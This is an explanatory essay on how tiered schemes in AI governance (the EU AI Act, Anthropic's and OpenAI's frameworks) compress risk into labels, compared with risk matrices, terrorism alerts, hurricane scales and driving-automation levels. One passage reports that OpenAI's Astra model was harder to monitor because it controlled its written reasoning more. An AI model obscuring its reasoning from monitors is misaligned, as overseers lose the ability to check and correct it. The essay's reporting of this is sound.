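# Tiered Level Schemes in AI Governance and What They Leave Out

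## What a level scheme is and how to read one

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems into a few named levels and attach heavier duties to the higher ones. Three of these labels often appear in the news. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, has a class of "high-risk" systems. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applies protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that a model named Astra had reached a level called "Critical".

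The three labels rank different things, so they are not points on one scale of danger. "High-risk" is mostly a matter of use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, the classification depends largely on what the maker intends a system for, so the same software can be high-risk when a school grades students with it but not when a restaurant writes menus with it. ASL-3 is a set of technical and operational safeguards. The term also covered models until October 2024, according to the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). "Critical" describes what a model can do, whatever protections surround it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the word for abilities that open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". In principle, all three kinds of label could apply to one model at once.

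### The terms

A level scheme, or tiered scheme, sorts systems, uses or safeguards into ordered, named classes. The classes form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner in second place may have lost by a fraction of a second or by a minute. An ordinal scale doesn't support arithmetic, even when its levels are numbered. Level 4 is above Level 2, but that doesn't mean it is twice as high, and an average of several levels has no meaning.

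A threshold is the stated condition at which something moves from one level to the next. It can be a number, an entry on a list of uses, or a description of an ability. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a description. A model meets it if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with only basic technical training "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. To apply this threshold, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful.

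Meeting a threshold triggers an obligation, which is whatever the law or policy requires at that level. Often the obligation is to put safeguards in place, which are measures that make misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model less likely or less harmful. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could copy them. Some obligations are not safeguards, such as a duty to publish a report, which does not stop an attack by itself.

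Residual risk, which OpenAI's 2023 text called "post-mitigation" risk, is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computers, but one company lets only a few vetted security firms use its model while another posts the weights online for anyone to download. The residual risks are very different even though the models have the same capability. The large schemes all address residual risk somewhere, but their labels don't show it. OpenAI requires an assessment of residual risk in the internal report on a model's safeguards, Anthropic promises in its policy to analyze "leftover risk" for each threat, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

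An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, took this form. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Published company policies like this one, which address severe risks from the most capable models, are called frontier safety frameworks.

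### Three systems and a cut at 70

Suppose a regulator scores AI systems for risk on a scale from 0 to 100 and calls everything at 70 or above "high" and everything else "low". System A scores 69, system B scores 71 and system C scores 99. A is low, and B and C are high. The label separates A from B, which are 2 points apart, and joins B to C, which are 28 points apart. Someone who saw only the labels would probably guess that B resembles C, when B is in fact fourteen times closer to A. (Psychologists have run experiments on whether people really do misread categories in this way.)

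Moving the cut doesn't solve this. With the cut at 72, A and B share a label again, but systems at 71 and 73 now get different labels. Adding levels helps keep very different systems from sharing a label, but it also separates more systems that are nearly equal. With ten bands of ten points each, systems in the same band can never be far apart, but there are nine cuts that can separate near-equals instead of one.

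Measurement error makes the trouble near the cut worse. Suppose the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points and are independent for A and B. A, whose true score is 69, then has about a 37 per cent chance of testing at 70 or above, and B has the same chance of testing below 70. The regulator gives both systems their correct labels only about 40 per cent of the time. In about 47 per cent of cases both get the same label, and in roughly 14 per cent the safer system is labelled "high" and the riskier one "low". C is almost ten standard deviations above the cut and practically never gets the wrong label. Levels are therefore most reliable for systems far from the cut, where few people were in doubt.

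The cut also changes which improvements developers have reason to make. B's developer can move it out of the upper class by lowering its score two points. Lowering C's score from 99 to 74 would improve safety far more but leave C in the upper class.

Unlike the example, real schemes usually have no score. The AI Act defines its high-risk class by lists of products and uses, with exceptions. OpenAI runs tests in which reaching a preset mark suggests that a threshold may be near, but its decision also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A reader who wants to know how far past the line such a system lies therefore has to rely on the evidence and someone's judgment of it.

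### Five questions for any scheme

Most of what a label leaves out can be recovered by asking the following.

1. What does the scheme rank? The answer can change while the word stays the same. OpenAI's framework of 2023 decided on release by a score taken after mitigation, and the company could not deploy a model that still stood at "high". Since 2025 "High" has described capability, and the company may release a High model once its safeguards are good enough. A "high" from 2023 and a "High" from 2026 are therefore not comparable: one is about leftover risk and the other about ability.

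2. Who assigns the level? Often it is the developer. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system appears on the list of high-risk uses may conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion, register the system and hand over the paperwork if the authorities ask, but needs nobody's agreement beforehand. The exception is closed to systems that profile people. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

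3. What evidence moves something up? A good deal depends on who carries the burden of proof. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company wrote that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it tightened security on that basis. By 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had positive evidence: the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. A scheme that acts on "cannot rule out" will catch more systems, some of them wrongly, than one that waits for a demonstration. Ruling a level out can also become a matter of opinion. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that doing so for one threshold, on automated AI research, was increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

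4. What obligation follows, and from when? For OpenAI, High means sufficient safeguards before release and suitable security during development, while Critical extends the full demand for safeguards to development itself, whether or not the company plans a release. In the European case the class is older than its duties. After an amendment of July 2026, the rules in the EU AI Act's *Article 6* apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products such as machinery, so in December 2026 the name has little legal force behind it.

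5. What can't a reader learn from the label? Two days after designating Astra as Critical, OpenAI released it, having concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. "Critical" was thus neither a ban nor a measure of residual risk. It was also a verdict on hacking ability alone. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, the company reported that Astra followed safety restrictions better than its predecessor did but was also harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning. Nobody could have worked out either fact from the level.

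### The case for levels

There are good reasons to use labels despite how much they leave out, and the oldest is proportion. A single rule for all AI would either burden harmless software with paperwork or be too lenient on dangerous systems. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Recital 26*, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the Act's reasons, calls for rules whose type and content match "the intensity and scope of the risks". Google DeepMind (2025) described its own framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". Levels make rules proportionate only if they affect what developers or regulators do. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" in its 2025 revision because neither had played any part in its actual work.

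Proportion alone would not require levels. In the toy example, the regulator could drop the labels and publish only the scores, which would be better for some purposes, such as setting an insurance premium that rises with each point. But many of the decisions at stake are all-or-nothing. A company releases a model or holds it back, and halts training or continues it. An outside laboratory tests the model or doesn't. These decisions require a threshold somewhere on the scale, and some nearly equal scores will fall on opposite sides of it whether or not anyone has named the two sides. A level scheme at least puts the threshold in writing.

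A level scheme also puts a commitment in writing early, before there is a finished product and a launch date to defend. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when by its own account models were far from the abilities described there. When Astra came close to them in August 2026, the company paused the internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, citing the framework as its reason. This is decent evidence that an advance commitment can shape conduct, though the account is the company's own and a serious security incident involving another of its models was fresh at the time.

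Voluntary promises are weak because whoever makes one can also revise it, and is most tempted to when a model reaches the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that same month that OpenAI was rewriting the document now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to the second part on its own. It argues that a lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. That argument may well be right, but the company's promise is now different from the one it made in 2023.

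Levels also give people in different organisations a common point of reference. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as the parallel for its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a Meta framework as a partial source for its criteria on which risks to track. GovAI regards the company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, shows what happens without fixed levels. For future capabilities, the company now asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe and no longer lists controls for each level, an approach it had found too rigid. It concedes in the same passage that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

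Finally, a stated threshold with a stated duty gives outsiders something to check. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic published a list of places where it had not followed its own rules to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", the late round would not have counted as a lapse. Anthropic found these lapses itself, and one of its remedies was to lengthen the interval to six months, so the episode is better evidence that the rules could be checked than that anyone outside was enforcing them. Some parts of a scheme are also easier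 to check than others. An outsider with the records can verify the date of a test, but two honest experts could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model's help to a novice was "meaningful".

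## How people read categories, colours and warning scales

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether labels mislead people in the way the cut at 70 suggests. They have mostly used things that are easier to measure than AI risk, such as lines, temperatures and distances on a map. In most experiments, labels distort people's judgment, usually modestly. But labels also help people use numbers they would otherwise ignore.

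### Lines, months and state borders

In the best-known experiment, from 1963, the psychologists Tajfel and Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5 per cent longer than the last. For some people, the four shorter lines were always labelled A and the four longer ones B. Others saw no letters, or letters unrelated to length. The people who saw the meaningful letters judged the longest A and the shortest B to be further apart in length than the others did.

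*Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives people's average estimates of how much longer the long lines were than the short ones. The true difference was 3.75 centimetres. People without useful labels already overestimated it at 4.44 centimetres, and useful labels raised the estimate by about a fifth, to 5.34 centimetres.

Tajfel and Wilkes did not find that a shared letter made lines seem more alike, but Krueger and Clement found this effect with calendar months. They asked 177 students at Brown University, in Providence, Rhode Island, to estimate the city's average high and low temperatures on 48 dates. Some pairs of dates eight days apart fell within one month, and others fell in two neighbouring months. Real temperatures did not change faster at the boundaries between months, but 85 per cent of the students estimated larger changes across a boundary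 than within a month.

In a second experiment, with 188 students, some estimated the temperature on 30 spring dates, spaced three days apart. Their estimates rose by an average of 2.74 degrees Fahrenheit between neighbouring dates in different months, compared with a real change of 0.95 degrees. Between neighbouring dates in the same month, they rose by 0.71 degrees, compared with a real change of 1.16. Other students judged dates from a single month and flattened the changes within it far less. Krueger and Clement concluded that flattening within months explained the whole effect. Someone who imagines each month as much the same throughout, but knows roughly how warm each one is, has to fit most of the spring's warming into the first days of April and May.

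If AI levels work like months, the more likely mistake is to treat everything inside a level as alike. Months also resemble a level scheme more than the lines do, because there are more than two of them and people have known them all their lives. The students knew the temperatures fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.91 between their estimates and the real temperatures over the year.

Classification experiments hint that familiarity with what a scheme measures protects readers from distortion by its labels, while familiarity with the labels may not. In *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, a repeat of Tajfel and Wilkes's 1963 experiment, Belgian and American participants estimated lengths in inches or centimetres. The labels distorted their answers more when the unit was unfamiliar. The researchers suggest that people rely on categories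 when they are unsure, which may also explain why others had trouble reproducing the original result. If so, an engineer who works with a test every day should depend less on the label than a newspaper reader does. However, Tajfel and Wilkes saw signs that the distortion grew as people gained experience with the classification itself. A reader can have this second kind of experience without the first, knowing a scheme's levels by heart but having little feel for what they measure.

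People can also see boundaries as barriers. In *Border Bias*, Mishra and Mishra (2010) asked volunteers from 32 US states to choose between a mountain home in Washington and one in Oregon. While choosing, the volunteers received news of an earthquake 200 miles from both homes. Some learned that it had struck Washington and others that it had struck Oregon. They judged the home in the affected state to be significantly riskier, although they had a map and knew that the distances were equal.

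An Association for Psychological Science article, also titled *Border Bias*, describes another of the experiments. The researchers told residents of Salt Lake City, Utah, about a radioactive waste facility being built 165 miles away. When the site was in neighbouring Nevada, people whose map had a thick, dark state line saw much less risk of contamination than people whose map had a light, dotted one.

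People don't always treat a state border as a barrier to risk. Gardiner (2015), in *Closer Than You Think*, ran a small pilot in which people chose between homes equally far from a gas-drilling site near the border of Massachusetts and New Hampshire. When the site was in Massachusetts, 31 of 50 people chose the New Hampshire home. When it was in New Hampshire, the split was 27 to 25. Nobody in these studies was a seismologist, and a specialist would probably do better, but most of the volunteers presumably knew that earthquakes cross state lines.

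### When a word helps someone use a number

People often ignore a number when they have no context for it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, gives the example of a 9 per cent risk. Many patients can't tell whether that is good or bad, so they leave it out of their decision.

*Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009) describes four experiments in which researchers gave people figures on the quality of medical care, sometimes adding boundary lines and labels such as "poor" and "excellent". People who saw these additions used the figures more in their judgments. The additions also led people who were less comfortable with numbers to rely less on an irrelevant mood. The effect held across diverse groups of adults, which makes this some of the best evidence that simple categories help people act on information.

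The labels worked because they supplied a judgment that readers could not make for themselves. Somebody had to decide where "poor" ended, and that person's influence grows with the weight readers give the word. In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) found another drawback when they compared words such as "high" and "low" uncertainty with numerical ranges. The words drew attention to uncertainty that people might have overlooked in a more complex display. But people were better at answering a question about a specific possible outcome with the ranges, and the words led some of them to make choices that conflicted with their own values.

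Studies of food labels provide evidence from outside the laboratory, though it is weaker. *Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior*, a review of research on young adults, covers nine studies of numerical labels. Seven found that the labels had little effect on what people bought or did not easily change it. One found a large benefit for cereal. The ninth, in the UK, Germany, Poland and Turkey, found that numbers, colour codes and health logos were about equally effective at steering shoppers to healthier food. Numbers alone therefore often fail to change what people buy, but categories do not always work better.

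Specialists probably gain less from evaluative words, because they can already interpret the numbers in their own field. But accountants still show framing effects, choosing differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Few people are specialists in everything an AI level covers, so a biologist reading a company's verdict on hacking ability may need the label as much as anyone.

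### What a risk matrix can and can't rank

Many organisations grade hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one axis and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating and often a colour. In workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green generally means tolerable and red means highly undesirable or intolerable. Yellow means that the organisation should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable before deciding whether to accept it.

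*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, showed that a grid of probability and severity can rank hazards in the wrong order. In the smallest such grid, both scales run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5 on each. A hazard above both cuts is high, one above only one cut is medium, and one below both is low. Risk is usually measured as probability times severity, which is the harm to expect on average. A factory might have to compare a leak with a fire.

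| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.405 | Medium |
| Fire | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.260 | High |

The leak carries about 56 per cent more expected harm than the fire, yet the matrix ranks it lower because the ratings overlap. A medium hazard on this grid can have a product anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and a high one anywhere between 0.25 and 1. The matrix is reliable only when comparing low hazards with high ones. Low hazards have products of at most 0.25 and high hazards have products of at least 0.25, so a high hazard is never smaller than a low one. Cox named this property weak consistency.

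How often the ranking goes wrong depends on where the hazards lie on the grid. If they are spread evenly, the matrix puts about 58 per cent of random pairs in the right order and about 5 per cent in the wrong order. The remaining 37.5 per cent get the same rating, so the matrix can't rank them. Cox applied a stricter test and counted only the pairs that a matrix can compare correctly and without ambiguity. For typical matrices, that share can be less than 10 per cent.

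The matrix makes worse errors when likelier hazards do less harm. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a product of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. One with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 has a product of 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium. Every low hazard on this line has a larger product than every medium one, so choosing between them at random would work better than using the ratings. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that probability and severity commonly have this inverse relationship, since many lists of risks mix frequent small mishaps with rare disasters.

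Expertise doesn't help if the reader sees only the ratings, because even a statistician who knows Cox's proof can't recover the product of probability and severity from a colour. But the proof assumes that someone has a probability and a severity to multiply. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that most criticism concerns grids with numbers behind them, and that researchers have paid little attention to grids based on judgment. Many AI schemes are closer to the second kind. Their ratings lose less information because there was no trustworthy number to begin with, but nobody can check whether they rank the risks in the right order.

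Sutherland and colleagues also tested what people understand from a matrix. They gave 1,426 people, matched to the UK population by age and sex, information about imaginary flood risks, either in a short text or in one of three grids. They asked 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more. Readers of an ordinary matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers, compared with 7.2 for readers of the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People given a grid whose cells grew larger towards the high end answered slightly more questions correctly than those given the text.

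Changing the labels had a much larger effect. In the UK's National Risk Register, the government's list of threats to the country, each step in likelihood is about five times the one before. In a second experiment, with 1,273 people, the researchers numbered the steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, and told everyone that each step was five times the last. People who saw the ordinary numbering still averaged only 7.6 correct answers, compared with 10.4 for the others. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions whose answers people could read straight off the new labels. The new numbering made the simplest questions very slightly harder.

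The experiment is relevant to numbered levels because 1, 2, 3 looks like equal steps even to people who have just learned that the steps are unequal. Scientists can misread unequal steps too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of American ecologists in which 93 per cent correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56 per cent correctly read graphs with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value. They suspect that experienced users of matrices may react differently from the public, but their experiments included too few such users to tell.

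Colour makes less difference than its popularity suggests. People largely agree on what colours mean. In one experiment that Gardiner describes, they associated "danger" with red, "warning" with orange and "caution" with yellow. Effects on behaviour are harder to find. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review, examines well-known research on whether briefly seeing red makes people do worse on tests. Of 50 results, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed.

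In *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) found signs that people prefer a safety measure that moves a hazard into a cell of a different colour, even when another measure would do more good. The effect did not hold consistently across their analyses. They suggest leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people without steering them, especially, and perhaps surprisingly, if the readers are good with numbers but untrained in using matrices. The developer of system B, just above the cut at 70, had a similar incentive to favour changes that cross a boundary.

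### The terrorism alert

The United States introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System on 12 March 2002, six months after the attacks of September 11. Its five colours were green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. According to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, the colours were meant to reflect both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity. Because the scheme combined these two axes of a risk matrix into a single colour, the public couldn't tell whether orange meant a likelier attack or a worse one.

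The US Homeland Security alert started at yellow. The Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* records that the government raised it to orange on 10 September 2002, citing intelligence about attacks timed for the anniversary of 9/11, and lowered it two weeks later. By early 2006 it had moved from yellow to orange and back seven times, according to the Transparency Policy Project. It reached red in August 2006, but only for three days and only for commercial flights from the United Kingdom to the United States. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports that the alert never fell below yellow before the system ended in April 2011.

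For the country as a whole, the five-level scale had only two levels in practice. OpenAI later had a similar experience with its "low" and "medium". One likely reason in the American case is that an official who lowered the alert to green would have taken the blame for any later attack, but lost nothing by leaving it at yellow. People soon stop learning anything from a level that never changes.

Even when the colour did change, most people had no way to act on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, the system's problems included vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures for states, businesses and the public. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) called an alert ineffective if it creates dread "without giving people anything to do in response". Federal agencies were better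 placed because each level triggered specific actions for them. Specialist readers could look up what orange required, whether or not they understood the threat any better than the public did.

In 2009 the department asked a task force of security experts and public officials to review the system. Its members found indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system" (quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*). They wanted to keep public alerts, which they thought had "enduring merit". According to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), they proposed clearer definitions and three levels instead of five. They also wanted a lower baseline but could not agree on whether to keep the colours.

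The task force also observed, in an extract published by Security Debrief, that the system had no staff of its own to manage it in a crisis. It called for criteria for issuing an alert, a protocol for applying them to new information, and another for giving the public the supporting evidence. Seven years after the launch, the reviewers were still asking for clear thresholds, which fewer colours would not have provided.

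The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began in 2011 without the colour scale. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that each alert now has an expected expiry date, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend or bring forward. Under the old system, yellow had no end date and stayed in place until someone lowered it. Expiry dates address the complaint about a permanent yellow, but they don't by themselves make warnings more specific.

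### Hurricane categories

Unlike the terrorism alert, which was vague about what it measured, the Saffir–Simpson hurricane scale measures one thing precisely, but people use it to judge several others. It sorts hurricanes into five categories by their highest sustained wind speed. Category 1 begins at 74 miles per hour, Category 2 at 96, Category 3 at 111, Category 4 at 130 and Category 5 at 157.

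Like other scales that divide a continuous range, these hurricane categories can separate storms of nearly equal force and group storms of quite different force. Wind pressure on a wall grows with the square of wind speed, so a storm at 111 miles per hour pushes less than 2 per cent harder than one at 110, which is a category lower. A storm at 156 pushes 44 per cent harder than one at 130, and both are in Category 4. Category 5 has no upper limit, and Hurricane Patricia reached about 215 miles per hour off the coast of Mexico in 2015.

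A more serious problem is that wind is not the main cause of death. Edward Rappaport of the US National Hurricane Center counted the deaths that Atlantic storms directly caused in the United States between 1963 and 2012, and found that water accounted for about 90 per cent of them. Storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, caused roughly half of all the deaths, and floods after heavy rain caused about a quarter. Wind caused between 5 and 10 per cent.

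A hurricane's category measures only wind speed, so it is a poor guide to flooding. Storm surge also depends on the storm's size and the shape of the coast and seabed, while flooding from rain depends heavily on how slowly the storm moves. Hurricane Katrina was a Category 3 when it struck the Mississippi coast in 2005, but it brought a higher surge there than Hurricane Camille had as a Category 5 in 1969. Hurricane Florence weakened from Category 4 to Category 1 before it reached North Carolina in 2018, but anyone who took this to mean that the danger was falling was mistaken, because the storm then dropped more than 30 inches of rain on parts of the state.

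Older versions of the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale listed typical surge heights next to the wind speeds. The National Hurricane Center removed the surge heights before the 2010 season because actual surges often didn't match them. This made the scale more accurate but narrower, and the categories kept the same numbers. The change did no harm to forecasters, who also read the surge and rainfall forecasts, but a resident who hears only "Category 1" may not realise that the category no longer covers surge.

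One remedy is to include storm surge and rain in a storm's category. Nadia Bloemendaal and colleagues proposed a Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale in 2021 that grades wind, surge and rain separately and then combines the grades into a single category. A storm with weak winds but a dangerous surge would get a high category. But the combined category doesn't show which hazard is severe, and the right response depends on that. Emergency managers tell coastal residents to "run from the water, hide from the wind". Separate warnings for each hazard give residents this information, and the National Hurricane Center has issued storm surge warnings since 2017.

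## Levels of driving automation

The levels of driving automation are numbers from 0 to 5 that carmakers, regulators and journalists use for cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. The manufacturer assigns the level, which records how the company has divided the work of driving between a person and a machine. Unlike a hurricane's category, which is based on measured wind speed, the level is not based on a measurement.

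The levels come from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first published in January 2014. Researchers at Google DeepMind later modelled a scale for artificial general intelligence on it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped to write the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021). ISO lists its own version, published under the same title (ISO/SAE, 2021), as due for revision.

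### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

J3016 covers the moment-to-moment work of driving and leaves out decisions such as where to go. That work is mainly steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events. A further job, called the fallback, is to take over or stop the car safely when the system fails or reaches its design limits.

At Level 0 the driver does all of this. The car may have automatic emergency braking, but that acts only for a moment and does not take over any of the driver's tasks. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a set speed regardless of traffic.

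At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it slows the car behind a slower one. At Level 2 the system does both at once, but the driver still has to watch the road and step in whenever necessary, without waiting for a warning.

Level 3 is the first level at which the system monitors the road. The person in the driver's seat can look away but must be able to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE compares noticing the request to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it. The person must also react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

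At Level 4 the system handles the fallback too. After a failure it might pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. Nobody on board has to respond, so a passenger can sleep. Level 5 differs only in that the system works wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, so SAE doesn't expect it to cope with a whiteout or a flooded road.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
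|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

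The driver's role changes much more between some levels than others. SAE lists the driver's duties at Levels 1 and 2 in almost the same words. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, and at Level 4 the driver becomes a passenger. Someone who reads the numbers as evenly spaced, as people tended to do with the numbered likelihoods in Sutherland and colleagues' experiment, will miss where the role changes most.

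### Older scales

Engineers sorted automation into levels long before cars could steer themselves. *Levels of What?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of such schemes that goes back to the 1950s. The best-known early scale is from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels describe who makes a decision. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At level ten, it decides whether to act and whether to tell the person afterwards.

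J3016 derives more directly from a scheme by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. SAE's task force largely adopted the German levels and added a sixth, full automation. Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, J3016 runs from human to machine, but it divides tasks between them instead of authority, so a car's level doesn't depend on whether it needs the driver's permission to change lanes.

### Why a higher level isn't a safer one

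SAE International's levels are ordered only by how much of the driving the system does. SAE explicitly denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3 or Level 2, and a level implies no judgment of how well a system drives. SAE also calls the levels nominal and not ordinal, which would make the numbers mere names. That overstates the point, since the same document describes a "step-wise progression" through the levels.

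A car with excellent emergency braking and stability control but no other automation is Level 0, yet it could easily be safer than a Level 2 car with worse brakes and an inattentive driver.

Each level applies to a feature rather than to the whole car, so one car can have features at several levels. SAE gives the example of a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The owner might drive it to work and then be a passenger, or outside the car, while it parks itself.

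Poor performance doesn't automatically change a feature's level. A Level 3 feature is still Level 3 if the person responsible for the fallback falls asleep, and a Level 5 system stays at Level 5 if it encounters a road it can't handle. SAE considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer intends the system and the person to do. The standard itself attaches no obligations to any level.

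### The conditions that the number omits

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer builds a system. It can include types of road, geographical areas, speeds, weather and times of day. In one SAE example, a driverless truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and only on specified roads.

SAE acknowledges that operating conditions and the division of roles are separate, and that for simplicity its scheme "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs both the level and the operating domain. The American terrorism alert system similarly merged probability and severity.

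A level given without its operational design domain does not distinguish between very different machines. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, and a robotaxi that drives among cyclists and delivery vans is also Level 4. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is harder to engineer than the shuttle, despite its lower number.

The permitted conditions can change while the level stays the same, as they have for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars are Level 4 because they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain areas. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain for northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a map on file with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo had also expanded onto freeways. Police1, a news site for police officers, reported that passengers could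 ride 45 miles from near San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport.

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two incidents behind the order. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Earlier fixes had failed to stop the cars from entering construction zones, and Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year.

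The company then stopped freeway rides in other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). As of 18 November, its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets, and the DMV had given no timeline for lifting the restriction. The DMV wanted proof that the system could reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

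Waymo's cars were Level 4 both before and after the order. Someone who knew only the level would not know that the cars had lost access to freeways, or what driving had led to that. Nor would they know of the company's claim that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is just as relevant to a passenger on a city street.

Strictly speaking, the order may not have changed the domain, because SAE defines a domain by what a system's makers designed it to do, and a ban changes only where the system is allowed to operate. By the same reasoning, a system that could drive anywhere in the United States would still be Level 5 if the law kept it out of Canada. California's map, however, uses "ODD", the standard abbreviation, for an area that regulators have approved. Anyone asking about a car's domain therefore has to specify whether they mean what the car can do or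 where it is allowed to drive.

### What drivers understand

Drivers need to know which tasks are still theirs, and a survey from July 2018 suggests that many can't work this out even from a definition. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues collected 292 completed surveys for *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, from respondents whose mean age was about 62. Respondents read a name and a definition for each of six types of automation, then chose which of four tasks they would perform: controlling speed, steering, monitoring the surroundings and responding in an emergency. They earned a point for each task they correctly selected or left blank.

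The mean score was 2.77 out of 4. Random answers would average 2, so this is a weak result. People did best near the two ends of the scale, where either the driver or the machine does nearly everything.

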